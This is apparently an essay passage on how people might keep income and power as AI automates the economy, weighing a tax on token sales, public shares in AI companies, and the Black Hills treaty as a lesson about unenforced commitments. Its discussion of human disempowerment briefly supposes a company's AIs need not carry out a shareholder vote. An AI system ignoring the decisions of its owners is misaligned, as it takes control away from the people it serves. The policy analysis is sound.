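People could try to secure their income before AIs or their owners stopped needing them. Irwin and colleagues recommend a percentage tax on sales of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and for which customers usually pay. Cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, would check the reported numbers. Governments would collect the tax where customers used the AI, so a country without AI companies could still raise money.

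Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes while they still have reasons to look after citizens. Once a tax exists, officials know how to collect it, people expect the benefits it pays for, and anyone who wants to abolish it has to act openly. But a later government could repeal it, and powerful countries might block it from the start.

The tax is also designed for an economy in which people are still the main consumers. To avoid discouraging investment, it would apply only to sales to final customers, not to sales of AI services between businesses. If an automated economy reinvested 99% of its output and sold people the remaining 1%, a 10% tax on those sales would raise only about 0.1% of output. Governments would also need to tax capital or computing power, and the firms that owned these would by then be much more powerful.

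Another option is to give everyone shares in AI companies, or in a public fund that owns them. People would then start with some capital instead of relying on a yearly decision to pay them. If the fund included people in poor countries, it would reach many whom *Life after work* leaves unprotected. But shares only protect people if others honour them. Directors could issue new shares to themselves, and a government could take over the fund. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* rejects the broader hope that owning capital would keep humans in power.

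In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there a few years later, and in 1877 Congress took the land. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back. The treaty gave them a valid legal claim that lasted over a century, but it did not let them keep control of the hills once the government had the power and a strong reason to take them.

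Early commitments are more likely to last if breaking them would also hurt those with the power to break them. People would therefore be safer owning the same kind of shares as powerful investors and AIs than owning special shares reserved for humans. Nobody could then cancel people's shares without casting doubt on everyone else's. Even so, these shares would protect people's income more reliably than their control over companies, since a shareholder vote counts for little if the company's AIs do not have to carry it out.
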